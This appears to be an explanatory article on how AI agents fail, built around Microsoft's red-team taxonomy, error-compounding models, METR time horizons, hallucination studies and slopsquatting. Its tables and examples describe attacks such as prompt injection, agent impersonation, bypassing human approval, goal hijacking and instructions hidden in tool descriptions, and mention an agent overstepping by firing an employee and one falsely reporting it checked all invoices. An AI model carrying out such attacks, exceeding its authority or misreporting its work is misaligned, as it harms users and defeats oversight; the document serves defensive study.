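# New and inherited failures in AI agents: which risks only agents have, and which older risks they make worse

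## What do "novel" and "existing" failures mean?

An AI agent is a system, with a generative model at its core, that chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. Some agent failures also occur in chatbots, which can likewise state falsehoods and show bias. Other failures require components that a chatbot lacks, such as a channel through which agents send each other messages. In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do, published a list that sorts agent failures by this difference. The team called a failure "novel" if only agents have it, and "existing" if other AI systems have it too but agents make it worse. It extended the list in June 2026.

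### From a generative model to an agent

A generative model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text, images or code and uses them to produce more material of the same kind. A language model, the usual core of an agent, writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of everything before it. On its own it can only return text, and any action that follows is taken by the person who reads it. Plain chatbots and image generators work this way and are non-agentic systems.

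Developers turn such a model into an agent by running it in a loop inside ordinary software. The software gives the model a goal and a set of tools, which are functions it can call to read or change something outside itself. A tool might search a mailbox, query a database or send money. The model writes out a call, the software executes it and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model picks another step. Planning is the part of this loop where the model breaks the goal into steps and revises them. Many agents can also store information in a memory and retrieve it in later steps or sessions. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of agent faults, cites multi-step reasoning, lasting internal state and contact with an outside environment as reasons agents may fail differently from conversational systems and traditional software.

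*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025), the Red Team's white paper, starts from the World Economic Forum's definition of agents as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals." Because this definition is broad, the paper breaks it down into five capabilities: autonomy, observing an environment, changing that environment, memory, and collaboration with other agents. Most agents have some or all of them. There is no sharp line between chatbots and agents, and a chatbot with a memory is already partway to being an agent.

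Take a company that wants help with its suppliers' invoices. It could build the assistant in three versions.

In the simplest case, a clerk pastes an invoice into a chatbot and asks when it is due. The chatbot answers, and the clerk makes the payment.

A more ambitious version is a single agent with access to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank. It reads and pays each invoice as it arrives, and remembers suppliers' bank details from month to month. The company might add a human approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's consent before making a payment above some amount.

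The last version is a team of three agents. A reader extracts the amount and the account number, a checker compares them with the original order, and a payer releases the money once the checker approves.

Bryan and colleagues also describe common patterns of agent design, and the payment assistant could follow several. It is event driven if the arrival of an invoice triggers it, and user driven if a clerk has to ask. It is declarative if the company fixes the sequence of steps, and evaluative if the company sets only a goal ("keep the suppliers paid") and lets the model choose the steps. A team of agents can be hierarchical, with an orchestrator that divides the task and assigns the parts, or collaborative, with agents of equal rank that try to reach a consensus. In a distributive team, agents from separate systems work together, and some of them may belong to someone else.

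Suppose the model invents an account number. In the chatbot version, the clerk gets a wrong answer and may notice, but in the agent version the number goes straight into a payment, and perhaps into memory, where it can corrupt next month's payment too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same path in general terms, from a hallucination (false content that a model presents as fact) to a wrong tool call and then to later steps. Microsoft's post for security teams, *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, likewise warns that an agent's failure does not stop at a single response, because the agent acts with real identities and permissions.

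### How the Red Team built its list

Microsoft had already published a catalogue of failures in traditional AI systems in 2019. In 2020 it worked with MITRE, an American research non-profit, and 11 other organisations on a matrix of attacks against machine learning, which grew into the public knowledge base MITRE ATLAS.

For agents, Microsoft describes three strands of work. Its Red Team catalogued the failures it had found while attacking the company's own agents. Others at Microsoft, including researchers, security responders, the Office of Responsible AI and groups building agents, vetted and refined the catalogue. The team also interviewed outside practitioners who were developing agents and agent frameworks. Bryan and colleagues put the interviews first and add that the team tried to make live systems fail, reviewed code and threat models, read the research literature, and talked to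 researchers about designs still in development.

Engineers call this procedure failure mode and effects analysis. Analysts list each distinct way a system can go wrong (a failure mode) and then trace its effects. The white paper lists eight effects, including misaligned action, denial of service, incorrect decisions, loss of users' trust and harm to users, and one failure mode can lead to several of them. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agents, similarly separates how a risk plays out in an agent's behaviour from the harm that results in the world. The distinction matters for the payment assistant because it could lose money through a hallucination, a forged approval or a thief's hidden instruction, and each needs a different fix.

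Engineers who use this method in manufacturing usually go on to score each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection. Bryan and colleagues give no scores. They call indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and they judge that impersonating an agent is likely to do less damage than compromising one. Apart from remarks like these, they don't rank the failures on their list. Scores would not necessarily help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates the severity of agent failures, but it describes these author-assigned ratings as illustrative.

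The entries also did not all come from incidents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, the June 2026 post that announced version 2.0, called the original "largely forward-looking". Bryan and colleagues sketch a scenario for each entry but report an experiment for only one, memory poisoning. So experienced attackers thought each failure on the April 2025 list was likely enough to plan for, but they had not necessarily seen it happen. They published no figures on how often any of the failures occurs.

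### The two definitions

Microsoft calls a failure mode novel if it is unique to agents and has not been observed in non-agentic generative systems. Bryan and colleagues give the example of failures in communication between agents. An existing failure mode, such as bias or hallucination, can already be observed in other AI systems but becomes more important in agents. According to Microsoft's announcement, this can happen because the failure has a greater impact or becomes more likely.

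The payment assistant shows the difference. An attacker could add an impostor agent with the checker's name to the team of three, and the payer might accept its approvals. The chatbot version cannot fail this way because it has no checker, no payer and no messages between them. All three versions can produce a wrong due date, but only the two that pay invoices can turn it into a late payment without a clerk acting on it.

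The definition of "novel" combines the claim that only an agent can fail this way with the claim that nobody has yet seen a non-agentic system do so. The second claim could be true merely because nobody has looked, even if the first is false. Whether a failure counts as novel also depends on the baseline, the class of earlier systems it is compared with. Microsoft compares agents with non-agentic generative AI, not with all earlier software, so impersonation of an agent counts as novel even though network administrators had to deal with impostor machines long before language models existed. This leaves plenty of room to dispute how individual failures are classified.

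The Red Team also divided the failures into security failures and safety failures. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, such as when an attacker changes what the system is trying to do. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society, such as when a system serves one group of people worse than another.

Microsoft's division between security and safety failures does not match the division between attacks and accidents. Microsoft lists "excessive agency" under security, but the scenario for it involves no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee. Microsoft lists "user impersonation" under safety, although a criminal could exploit it for phishing.

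### The list of April 2025

Ten of the 27 entries are novel and 17 are existing. The white paper uses more than one name for two of them. "Function compromise and malicious functions" also appears as "tool compromise", and "memory poisoning and theft" also appears as "memory poisoning".

| Class | Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, security | Agent compromise | An attacker gives an existing agent new instructions, or replaces its model with a malicious one |
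| Novel, security | Agent injection | An attacker adds a malicious agent to a multi-agent system |
| Novel, security | Agent impersonation | A malicious agent poses as one that the other agents accept |
| Novel, security | Agent flow manipulation | An attacker ends, redirects or reorders the steps, for instance to skip a security check |
| Novel, security | Agent provisioning poisoning | An attacker tampers with the process that creates new agents |
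| Novel, security | Multi-agent jailbreaks | Exchanges between agents build up a prompt that defeats the safeguards while evading filters for known attacks |
| Novel, safety | Intra-agent responsible-AI issues | Harmful language in messages between agents reaches a user through the output or the logs |
| Novel, safety | Harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios | An agent that balances people's competing needs favours some of them |
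| Novel, safety | Organizational knowledge loss | Staff lose skills and relationships after handing the work to agents |
| Novel, safety | Prioritization leading to user safety issues | An agent puts its objective ahead of people's safety or of other systems |
| Existing, security | Memory poisoning and theft | An attacker plants content in an agent's memory that shapes later actions |
| Existing, security | Targeted knowledge base poisoning | An attacker plants false or malicious data in an agent's reference material |
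| Existing, security | Cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA), Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection | An agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads |
| Existing, security | Human-in-the-loop bypass | An attacker gets round the human approval step, or tricks or tires a person into consenting |
| Existing, security | Function compromise and malicious functions | An attacker tampers with a tool or with what it returns |
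| Existing, security | Incorrect permissions | An agent has wider access than its user, and an attacker takes advantage of it |
| Existing, security | Resource exhaustion | An attacker makes an agent use up computing resources that others need |
| Existing, security | Insufficient isolation | An agent's actions, such as running code, reach systems outside its intended scope |
| Existing, security | Excessive agency | An agent with too little direction takes decisions that nobody expected of it |
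| Existing, security | Loss of data provenance | Data lose their labels of origin or secrecy on the way between agents or components |
| Existing, safety | Insufficient transparency and accountability | Poor logs leave nobody able to explain a decision |
| Existing, safety | User impersonation | An agent passes for a human without disclosing that it is an AI |
| Existing, safety | Parasocial relationships | A user becomes attached to an agent in a way that harms the user |
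| Existing, safety | Bias amplification | An agent stores a user's bias and repeats it, or passes bias on to other agents |
| Existing, safety | Insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent | An agent asks for approval without giving a person enough information to judge |
| Existing, safety | Hallucinations | An agent presents false information as fact |
| Existing, safety | Misinterpretation of instructions | An agent mistakes what the user wants and acts on the mistake |

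For each existing failure, Bryan and colleagues briefly explain why the risk is greater in agents, most often citing autonomy.

Seven of the ten novel entries concern systems with more than one agent. These are all six security entries and the one about harmful language between agents. Only three could arise in the single payment agent: it could favour some suppliers over others, leave a finance department that no longer knows how to pay its bills, or pursue its objective at the expense of people or other systems. Microsoft's classification therefore implies that moving from a chatbot to one agent mostly makes old failures worse, and that most of the new failures come from adding more agents.

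### What the list leaves out

Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that agents inherit the failures of the models inside them, but they list an inherited failure as "existing" only if the agentic setting adds something to it. Their list has no entry for a payment agent that writes a rude email to a supplier, because any chatbot might do the same. It does cover one agent abusing another in private messages that a clerk later finds in a log, and it classes that failure as novel. A company that tested its agent only against Microsoft's 27 entries would therefore miss ordinary faults of the model. *AgentDoG* is more inclusive and has a separate category for failures in which an agent's text is itself harmful, such as offensive content, and no tool call is involved.

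Bryan and colleagues also caution that the list is not exhaustive and that not every entry applies to every agent. It focuses more on attacks, as one might expect from a red team, with 16 of the 27 entries under security. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which presents a taxonomy from the viewpoint of the person delegating a task, divides earlier work on agent failures into work on safety and security and work on operational breakdowns, such as failures of coordination between agents. Microsoft's list belongs mainly to the first group. It has no entry for a reader and a checker that merely misunderstand each other and leave an invoice unpaid.

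### The additions of June 2026

Microsoft says four developments led to version 2.0. One is that open-source frameworks for building agents spread quickly. Microsoft's main example is OpenClaw, which was released in January 2026 and spawned more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. Within the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and credentials, and the add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, including password stealers disguised as trading bots.

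The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the de facto standard for connecting models to outside tools, and 99 catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software appeared in 2025. Computer-use agents, which operate programs through the screen as a person would, moved from research into production. The Red Team had also by then tested deployed agents for a year. Those tests confirmed some of the 2025 predictions and falsified others, though Microsoft's post does not identify which ones failed.

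The update added seven failure modes.

| Added mode | What goes wrong | Microsoft's comparison with earlier failures |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin, tool definition or other outside component carries instructions that change an agent's behaviour | Expressly novel; a traditional supply-chain attack delivers malicious code |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's final goal without fully compromising the agent | Version 1.0 did not separate this sufficiently from agent compromise |
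| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and an orchestrator fails to verify them | Resembles "confused deputy" flaws, in which a privileged program misuses its authority on another's behalf |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Images or screen elements that look harmless to people carry instructions for the agent | No meaningful precedent in version 1.0 |
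| Session context contamination | Data that an attacker introduces early in a session bias later steps, and no single step sets off a safeguard | None given |
| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into tool protocols, for instance to override another server's behaviour | Updates the older entry on function compromise |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | An agent reveals its tools, memory interfaces or the rules that trigger human approval | In single-turn chat, such leaks mostly damage reputation |

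Supply chain compromise is the only one of the seven that Microsoft expressly calls novel in the post. Suppose the company downloads a currency converter for the payment assistant from a public registry. The model reads the converter's written description to learn when to use it, and an attacker has slipped an instruction about payments into that description. The converter's code can be clean, so a scanner that looks for malicious code would miss the harmful part, which is a sentence in ordinary language. Microsoft argues that this is novel because the route of attack did not exist before agents began to take such descriptions from outside registries.

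Some of the other six seem to fit the April 2025 definitions of novel or existing failures. Inter-agent trust escalation looks novel because it needs a chain of agents. Capability disclosure looks existing, since Microsoft compares it with leaks from chatbots. So does plugin abuse, which extends an entry already listed as existing. Session context contamination is harder to place, because an early falsehood could also distort the context that builds up in a long chatbot conversation.

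Novel failures are not necessarily more dangerous than existing ones. In the year of tests behind version 2.0, Microsoft's red teamers exploited the bypass of human approval more consistently than any other failure, and indirect prompt injection remained their most reliable way into a system. Both had been classed as existing failures since April 2025.

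## Why does an old flaw do more damage in an agent?

Some existing failures become both more likely and more harmful in agents, while others become only more harmful. Bryan and colleagues expect memory poisoning to be more likely because most agent designs rely on memory, and more harmful because agents act with more autonomy. For indirect prompt injection, they mention only the greater harm. Likelihood and impact call for different remedies, since a better model may make fewer wrong payments without reducing the loss from each one.

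### Five causes of amplification

An agent takes more steps than a chatbot and can go wrong at each one. A clerk who asks a chatbot for an invoice's due date gets one answer. An agent that pays the invoice has to find the email, read the amount, identify the supplier, choose the account and send the money. An agent can also repeat a mistake very quickly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical case in which a loop makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service.

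An error does more harm when an agent acts on it directly. If an agent makes a mistaken payment, for example, the bank may not be able to reverse it.

Agents also work with fewer human checks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* defines an agent partly as a system that people oversee much less often than it acts. Bryan and colleagues expect developers to reserve human approval for high-value actions, or to ask for it only once for each combination of agent and action. In the second case, a clerk who approves the payment agent's first bank transfer has in effect approved all the later ones.

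An agent with memory can carry an error from one task into later ones. If it saves a wrong account number, for example, it may use that number again for next month's payment. A chatbot without memory would not carry the error into a new conversation.

Errors can also spread to other components. A wrong amount may pass from the payment tool into the ledger, and from there into the cash forecast and the tax return. The error may also reach other agents. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of how models handle their own mistakes, points out that one agent's intermediate reasoning often becomes another agent's input without human review.

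*Trustworthy Agentic AI* has a similar list of five features, but with open-endedness instead of memory. Open-endedness means that agents encounter situations their designers did not anticipate, which would make errors more frequent even if each error did no more harm.

### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula combines these causes:

Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × R × H

- N is the number of decisions the system makes.
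- p is the share of those decisions that are wrong.
- c is the share of errors that a person or a program catches before they take effect.
- R is the number of decisions that an uncaught error affects, counting the one in which it arose.
- H is the average harm each time an error takes effect.

More steps increase N, and direct action tends to increase H. Fewer human checks lower c. Memory and spread both increase R.

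Suppose the chatbot and the single payment agent each make 1,000 decisions a month and get 1% of them wrong, which is ten errors each. (All figures in this example are invented.) The clerk who uses the chatbot catches 95% of its errors, so an average of 0.5 errors a month get through. Each of these does harm once, so the expected harm is 0.5H a month, or one harmful error every two months.

The agent's checks catch only half of its errors, so five get through. Because the agent stores and reuses its results, each of the five affects three decisions. The expected harm is 15H, thirty times the chatbot's, although the underlying model is no worse. Weaker checking accounts for a factor of ten and reuse for a factor of three. The example favors the agent by keeping N and H the same for both systems. If the agent needed five decisions where the chatbot needed one, its expected harm would be 150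 times the chatbot's.

The formula multiplies averages, which can mislead when the quantities are related. For instance, an approval step for payments above £10,000 catches the most expensive mistakes, so the errors that slip through cost less than the average error. H should then be the average for those errors only. The formula still works when errors are not independent, because ten errors a month is still ten if they all occur on the same afternoon. Independence does matter when estimating how likely a long task is to finish without an error.

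### How errors compound

Many tasks fail if any one step fails. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, an agent has a 60.5% chance (0.99^50) of getting 50 steps right, and the other 39.5% of runs contain at least one error. If checks catch 90% of errors as they arise, the rate of uncaught errors drops to 0.1% per step, and only 4.9% of runs contain one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses this calculation to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of a flawless run falls to a given level s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(1 − p), where p is the error rate per step. At a 1% error rate, the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 0.1% it takes 693 steps. That improvement would look tiny on a test of single answers, a rise from 99% to 99.9%, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

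The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first two.

### When one error leads to another

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, explains that an early mistake changes the situation in which an agent makes later decisions. If the payment agent files an invoice under the wrong supplier, it will look up the wrong bank details and compare the amount with the wrong order, even if it makes no further mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on agents for long tasks, describes how a shared history can carry an error from one part of a task into unrelated decisions. One remedy is to divide the task into smaller goals and give the model only the context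 it needs for each.

Sinha and colleagues tested for a more direct effect, whether models make more mistakes after seeing their own. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models they tested were near perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

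To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's previous answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was, an effect they call self-conditioning. Some models also got worse when the record was entirely correct, because it was long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost unaffected by length but still did worse when the record contained errors. Errors may lead to more errors because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

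Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it does not change the 39.5% calculated above. It adds errors to runs that already contain one, which raises the average error rate p in the harm formula. An accountant who finds one wrong total in an agent's log therefore has reason to check the later entries especially carefully.

The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues switched on the "thinking" mode of the Qwen3 models, which makes a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, which may be why the wrong ones did no damage.

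Thinking helps less when the model has to work with the flawed material. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two incorrect attempts, and told the models to check the attempts first. Performance typically dropped by 10–20%. On a set of competition problems from 2025, one wrong attempt reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 91% to 85%, although on another set it made almost no difference. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set. Most models still did worse even when they were told that the attempt was wrong.

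Agents on real tasks usually have to build on their earlier work, so their situation is closer to Cheng and colleagues' experiment than to keeping a running total, which a model can recompute. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks, looking for cases where an agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resemble self-conditioning. These are rough judgements, and an agent may repeat a mistake for other reasons, such as not knowing a better method.

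### How reliability falls as tasks get longer

METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, measured how their success depends on task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and established how long people need for each. It then fitted a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve passes through 50%. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%.

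The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. If T50 is its 50% horizon and t is the length of the task, then

success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life. It would hold if a long task were a chain of subtasks and the agent had to succeed at every one. It is therefore a continuous version of the compounding above. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

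Ord's formula predicts that any agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noisy data.

Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from Anthropic, fits Ord's formula much less well. METR put its 50% horizon at 289 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a half-life of 289 minutes, Ord's formula would predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a failure rate of about 6% on 27-minute tasks, where METR's curve gives 20%. A company that knew only about the five-hour horizon could badly underestimate how often the agent fails at half-hour jobs.

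The 289-minute figure is uncertain because the original suite contained few long tasks. METR (2026) later expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. A single half-life still does not fit the results. Zhao (2026) fitted curves to the newer data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and these imply a ratio of at most 0.25 for nine of the ten frontier models.

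Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that uses a more flexible curve, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall over time. The risk is constant when the curve's parameter k is 1 and falls over time when k is lower. Estimates of k cluster around 0.6 for agents, compared with 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 would give a ratio of about 0.15, still well above the figure for Opus 4.5, whose results Ord says puzzle him. He also calls the horizons for 99% reliability "deeply uncertain", because two curves that fit the data about equally well give horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

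A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. Together, they give an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21, even though the risk of failure is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that, on the type of curve METR uses, any ratio of 0.25 or less could come from such a mixture. The Opus 4.5 figures are therefore evidence against a single half-life for all tasks, but they do not rule out a constant risk within each task.

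Zhao used METR's repeated runs of the same tasks to try to separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others of the same length, much of the curve's shape must come from differences between tasks. Zhao found no clear sign that the risk falls as a task goes on for any model, and for five frontier models on the older suite, the results suggested that it rises. A similar result on the newer suite disappeared when Zhao analysed tasks with measured human times separately from those with estimated times. The method also relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and an apparent rise could simply mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

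METR's horizons measure success, which is only part of what goes into the harm formula. An agent that gives up on an invoice and one that pays the wrong supplier have both failed, but the harm is very different. The figures also do not transfer easily to other kinds of work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly.

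### When agents correct themselves

Tools and repeated attempts can also make an agent safer than a chatbot. An agent can look up a fact that a chatbot would have to recall, which lowers p. It can test its own work and fix what fails, which raises c. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for their 2025 study and saw models become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

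*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents or moved between applications. It identified 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on tasks in desktop and browser applications and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks. Half of the recoveries took at most two steps on the application tasks and at most three on the web tasks, but the slowest took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

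After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. This looks like the reverse of self-conditioning. One difference is that the record in these runs contained a successful correction as well as the mistake. Some types of error may also be easier to fix.

Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some errors, about the same as when they recovered from none (20.6%). These are correlations, and easier tasks may produce both more recoveries and more successes.

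The recovery rate also differs from c, which includes only errors caught before they take effect. An agent that types a city into the wrong box can delete it two steps later, but if it sends money to the wrong account, it may not be able to reverse the transfer by then.

Self-correction works best when something outside the model exposes the mistake. *The Horizon Gap* reports that without such feedback, asking a model to review its own reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy and can reduce it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* found that nine models flagged a false claim more often when it was labelled as coming from an outside source than when the identical words appeared as the model's own, but the change of label did not improve their final answers. METR's transcripts fit this pattern, since agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback.

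The payment agent could get useful feedback from a register of suppliers' bank details. With p at 1% and R at 3, the agent would have to catch 98.3% of its errors to do as little harm as the chatbot. But if looking up every account number cuts the error rate to 0.2%, and automatic checks catch 95% of the remaining errors, expected harm falls to 0.3H. That is below the chatbot's 0.5H, even though each uncaught error still affects three decisions. This works only if the agent cannot write its own mistakes into the register, because a wrong number entered last month would pass this month's check.

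## What happens to hallucination and bias when the model can act?

Bryan and colleagues illustrate hallucination in agents with a laboratory accident. An agent that controls robotic equipment needs a material's melting point in order to heat it. The agent works out the figure from its own knowledge, gets a temperature that is too high, and damages the equipment. A chatbot could have produced the same wrong figure, but it would have caused damage only if a chemist had set the furnace to that temperature.

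The scenario ends there, but the false temperature could spread further. It appears first in the model's output, then as a heating step in the agent's plan, and then as an argument (a value passed to a tool) in the call that sets the furnace. If the agent also saves it to the laboratory's database, anyone who later looks up the melting point will find it among the measured values.

The melting point is a fact about the world, and chatbots get such facts wrong too. An agent can also be wrong about its tools and about its own work. The payment assistant could go wrong in all of these ways:

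| What is false | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | The agent applies a tax rate that it made up | An outside source |
| A tool or an argument | The agent tries to open an invoice file that does not exist | The software that runs the call |
| A belief about the state of the task | A bank transfer times out, and the agent carries on as if it had gone through | A fresh look at the account |
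| A report of success | The agent tells the clerk that it checked all 40 invoices, but it opened only 30 | The log of its tool calls |

A false belief about the task often, but not always, leads to a false report. For example, an agent whose log shows ten unopened invoices has all the information it needs to report honestly.

### Invented files, tools and arguments

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, measured how often coding agents refer to things that do not exist. Every tool call takes certain conditions for granted. A call that opens a file, for instance, assumes that the file is there. If φ(a) is the set of conditions that a call a assumes, and s is the state of the agent's workspace just before the call, then the false assumptions are

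H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : p is false in s}

Shan and colleagues count the call as hallucinated if this set contains anything. Their definition ignores how the model arrived at the call, so a sensible guess about a file's location counts as a hallucination if the file is somewhere else.

The researchers applied the definition to 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, software that lets a language model fix bugs in real programs. Automatic filters flagged suspicious tool calls, and two of the researchers checked these against the state of the workspace at the time of each call. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (7.9%) were hallucinated. At least one occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Across all runs the figure was 43.9%, but that depends on the mix of runs in the sample, which had about four failed runs for every successful one.

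About 43% of the hallucinated calls involved a wrong file, path or folder, and 42% involved missing Python modules or functions. Nearly all the rest broke the rules of the agent's own tools, for example by using the wrong format for a command.

These errors mostly waste time. The software rejects the call, the model reads the error message and the agent tries again. Agents that recovered needed a median of three extra steps and 22,400 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). But in 30.3% of the cases that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never retried the call. It carried on for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task.

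The researchers also built a detector, StateMirror, which checks a call's assumptions before the call runs. About 94% of its warnings were correct, and judging by its published scores, it caught about 72% of the hallucinated calls. On 79 tasks, it reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agents completed about as many tasks as without it.

An error message appears only if the thing the agent invented does not exist. If the payment agent makes up an account number that belongs to nobody, the bank returns the money. But if the number belongs to a stranger, the payment goes through, and a detector that checks only whether accounts exist will miss the error. *AgentDoG* lists this failure separately, as choosing the correct tool but giving it wrong or unsafe parameters.

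Benchmarks of agent hallucination describe further variants. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collects cases from earlier tests, including one in which agents operating office software invented buttons that were not on the screen. It also notes that these errors are hard to reproduce because they vary from run to run. *AgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for tracing a hallucination back to the step that caused it, covers agents that skip a necessary tool call or make an irrelevant one. Neither benchmark is a good guide to how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because *MIRAGE-Bench* is designed to provoke them and *AgentHallu* kept only runs that were hard to judge.

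### Invented software packages

Researchers were studying one kind of invented argument, the name of a software package, before coding agents were common. Programmers rarely write all their code themselves, so they install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and nobody reviews a first upload.

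In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 language models write 576,000 code samples. Some of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of real packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

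An attacker can exploit this by finding out which package names models tend to invent and publishing malicious code under one of them, a practice now known as slopsquatting. Installing the invented package would otherwise fail with an error, but now the package exists and installs normally. This also defeats the obvious defence of checking each name against the registry, as Spracklen and colleagues point out.

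The attack works only if a user installs whatever the model suggests without enough checking. Some programmers do this, but others would notice an unfamiliar name. An agent with permission to install packages can run the install command itself, so the chance that somebody notices depends on whether the developer has built in a check.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best commercial model of 2024. The large gap between commercial and open models had closed for the one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, which invented 4.8% of its packages, no more than some of the commercial models.

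The comparison has some weaknesses. Churilov checked every candidate against the live registries, a stricter procedure that lowered the rates by about a fifth from earlier versions of the study. The 2024 figures were not corrected this way, so the comparison may favor the newer models. But Churilov ran one model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money and used two others without extended thinking, and more reasoning might have produced better results. Both studies tested models that only wrote code. An agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error and can look for a real one, unless an attacker has already registered a package under that name.

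Attackers do not seem to register the invented names very often. About 1% of the names acquired a real package within six months. An early list of the names was accidentally public during that time, but the names on it were no more likely to be registered than the others. Churilov did find at least 23 suggested names that had once been used for malware, and one invented name that somebody registered with malware after the tests. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of those names can reach users of several products.

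### How one invented name spread

In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an npm package called react-codeshift. No package by that name had existed before, but 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for AI agents to install it. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that the package began to receive downloads even though it was empty.

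Aikido traced the package name to a single upload of 47 agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A language model had written the files and invented the name, apparently by merging the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. People copied the files into other projects and translated them into Japanese, and it seems nobody tried the command.

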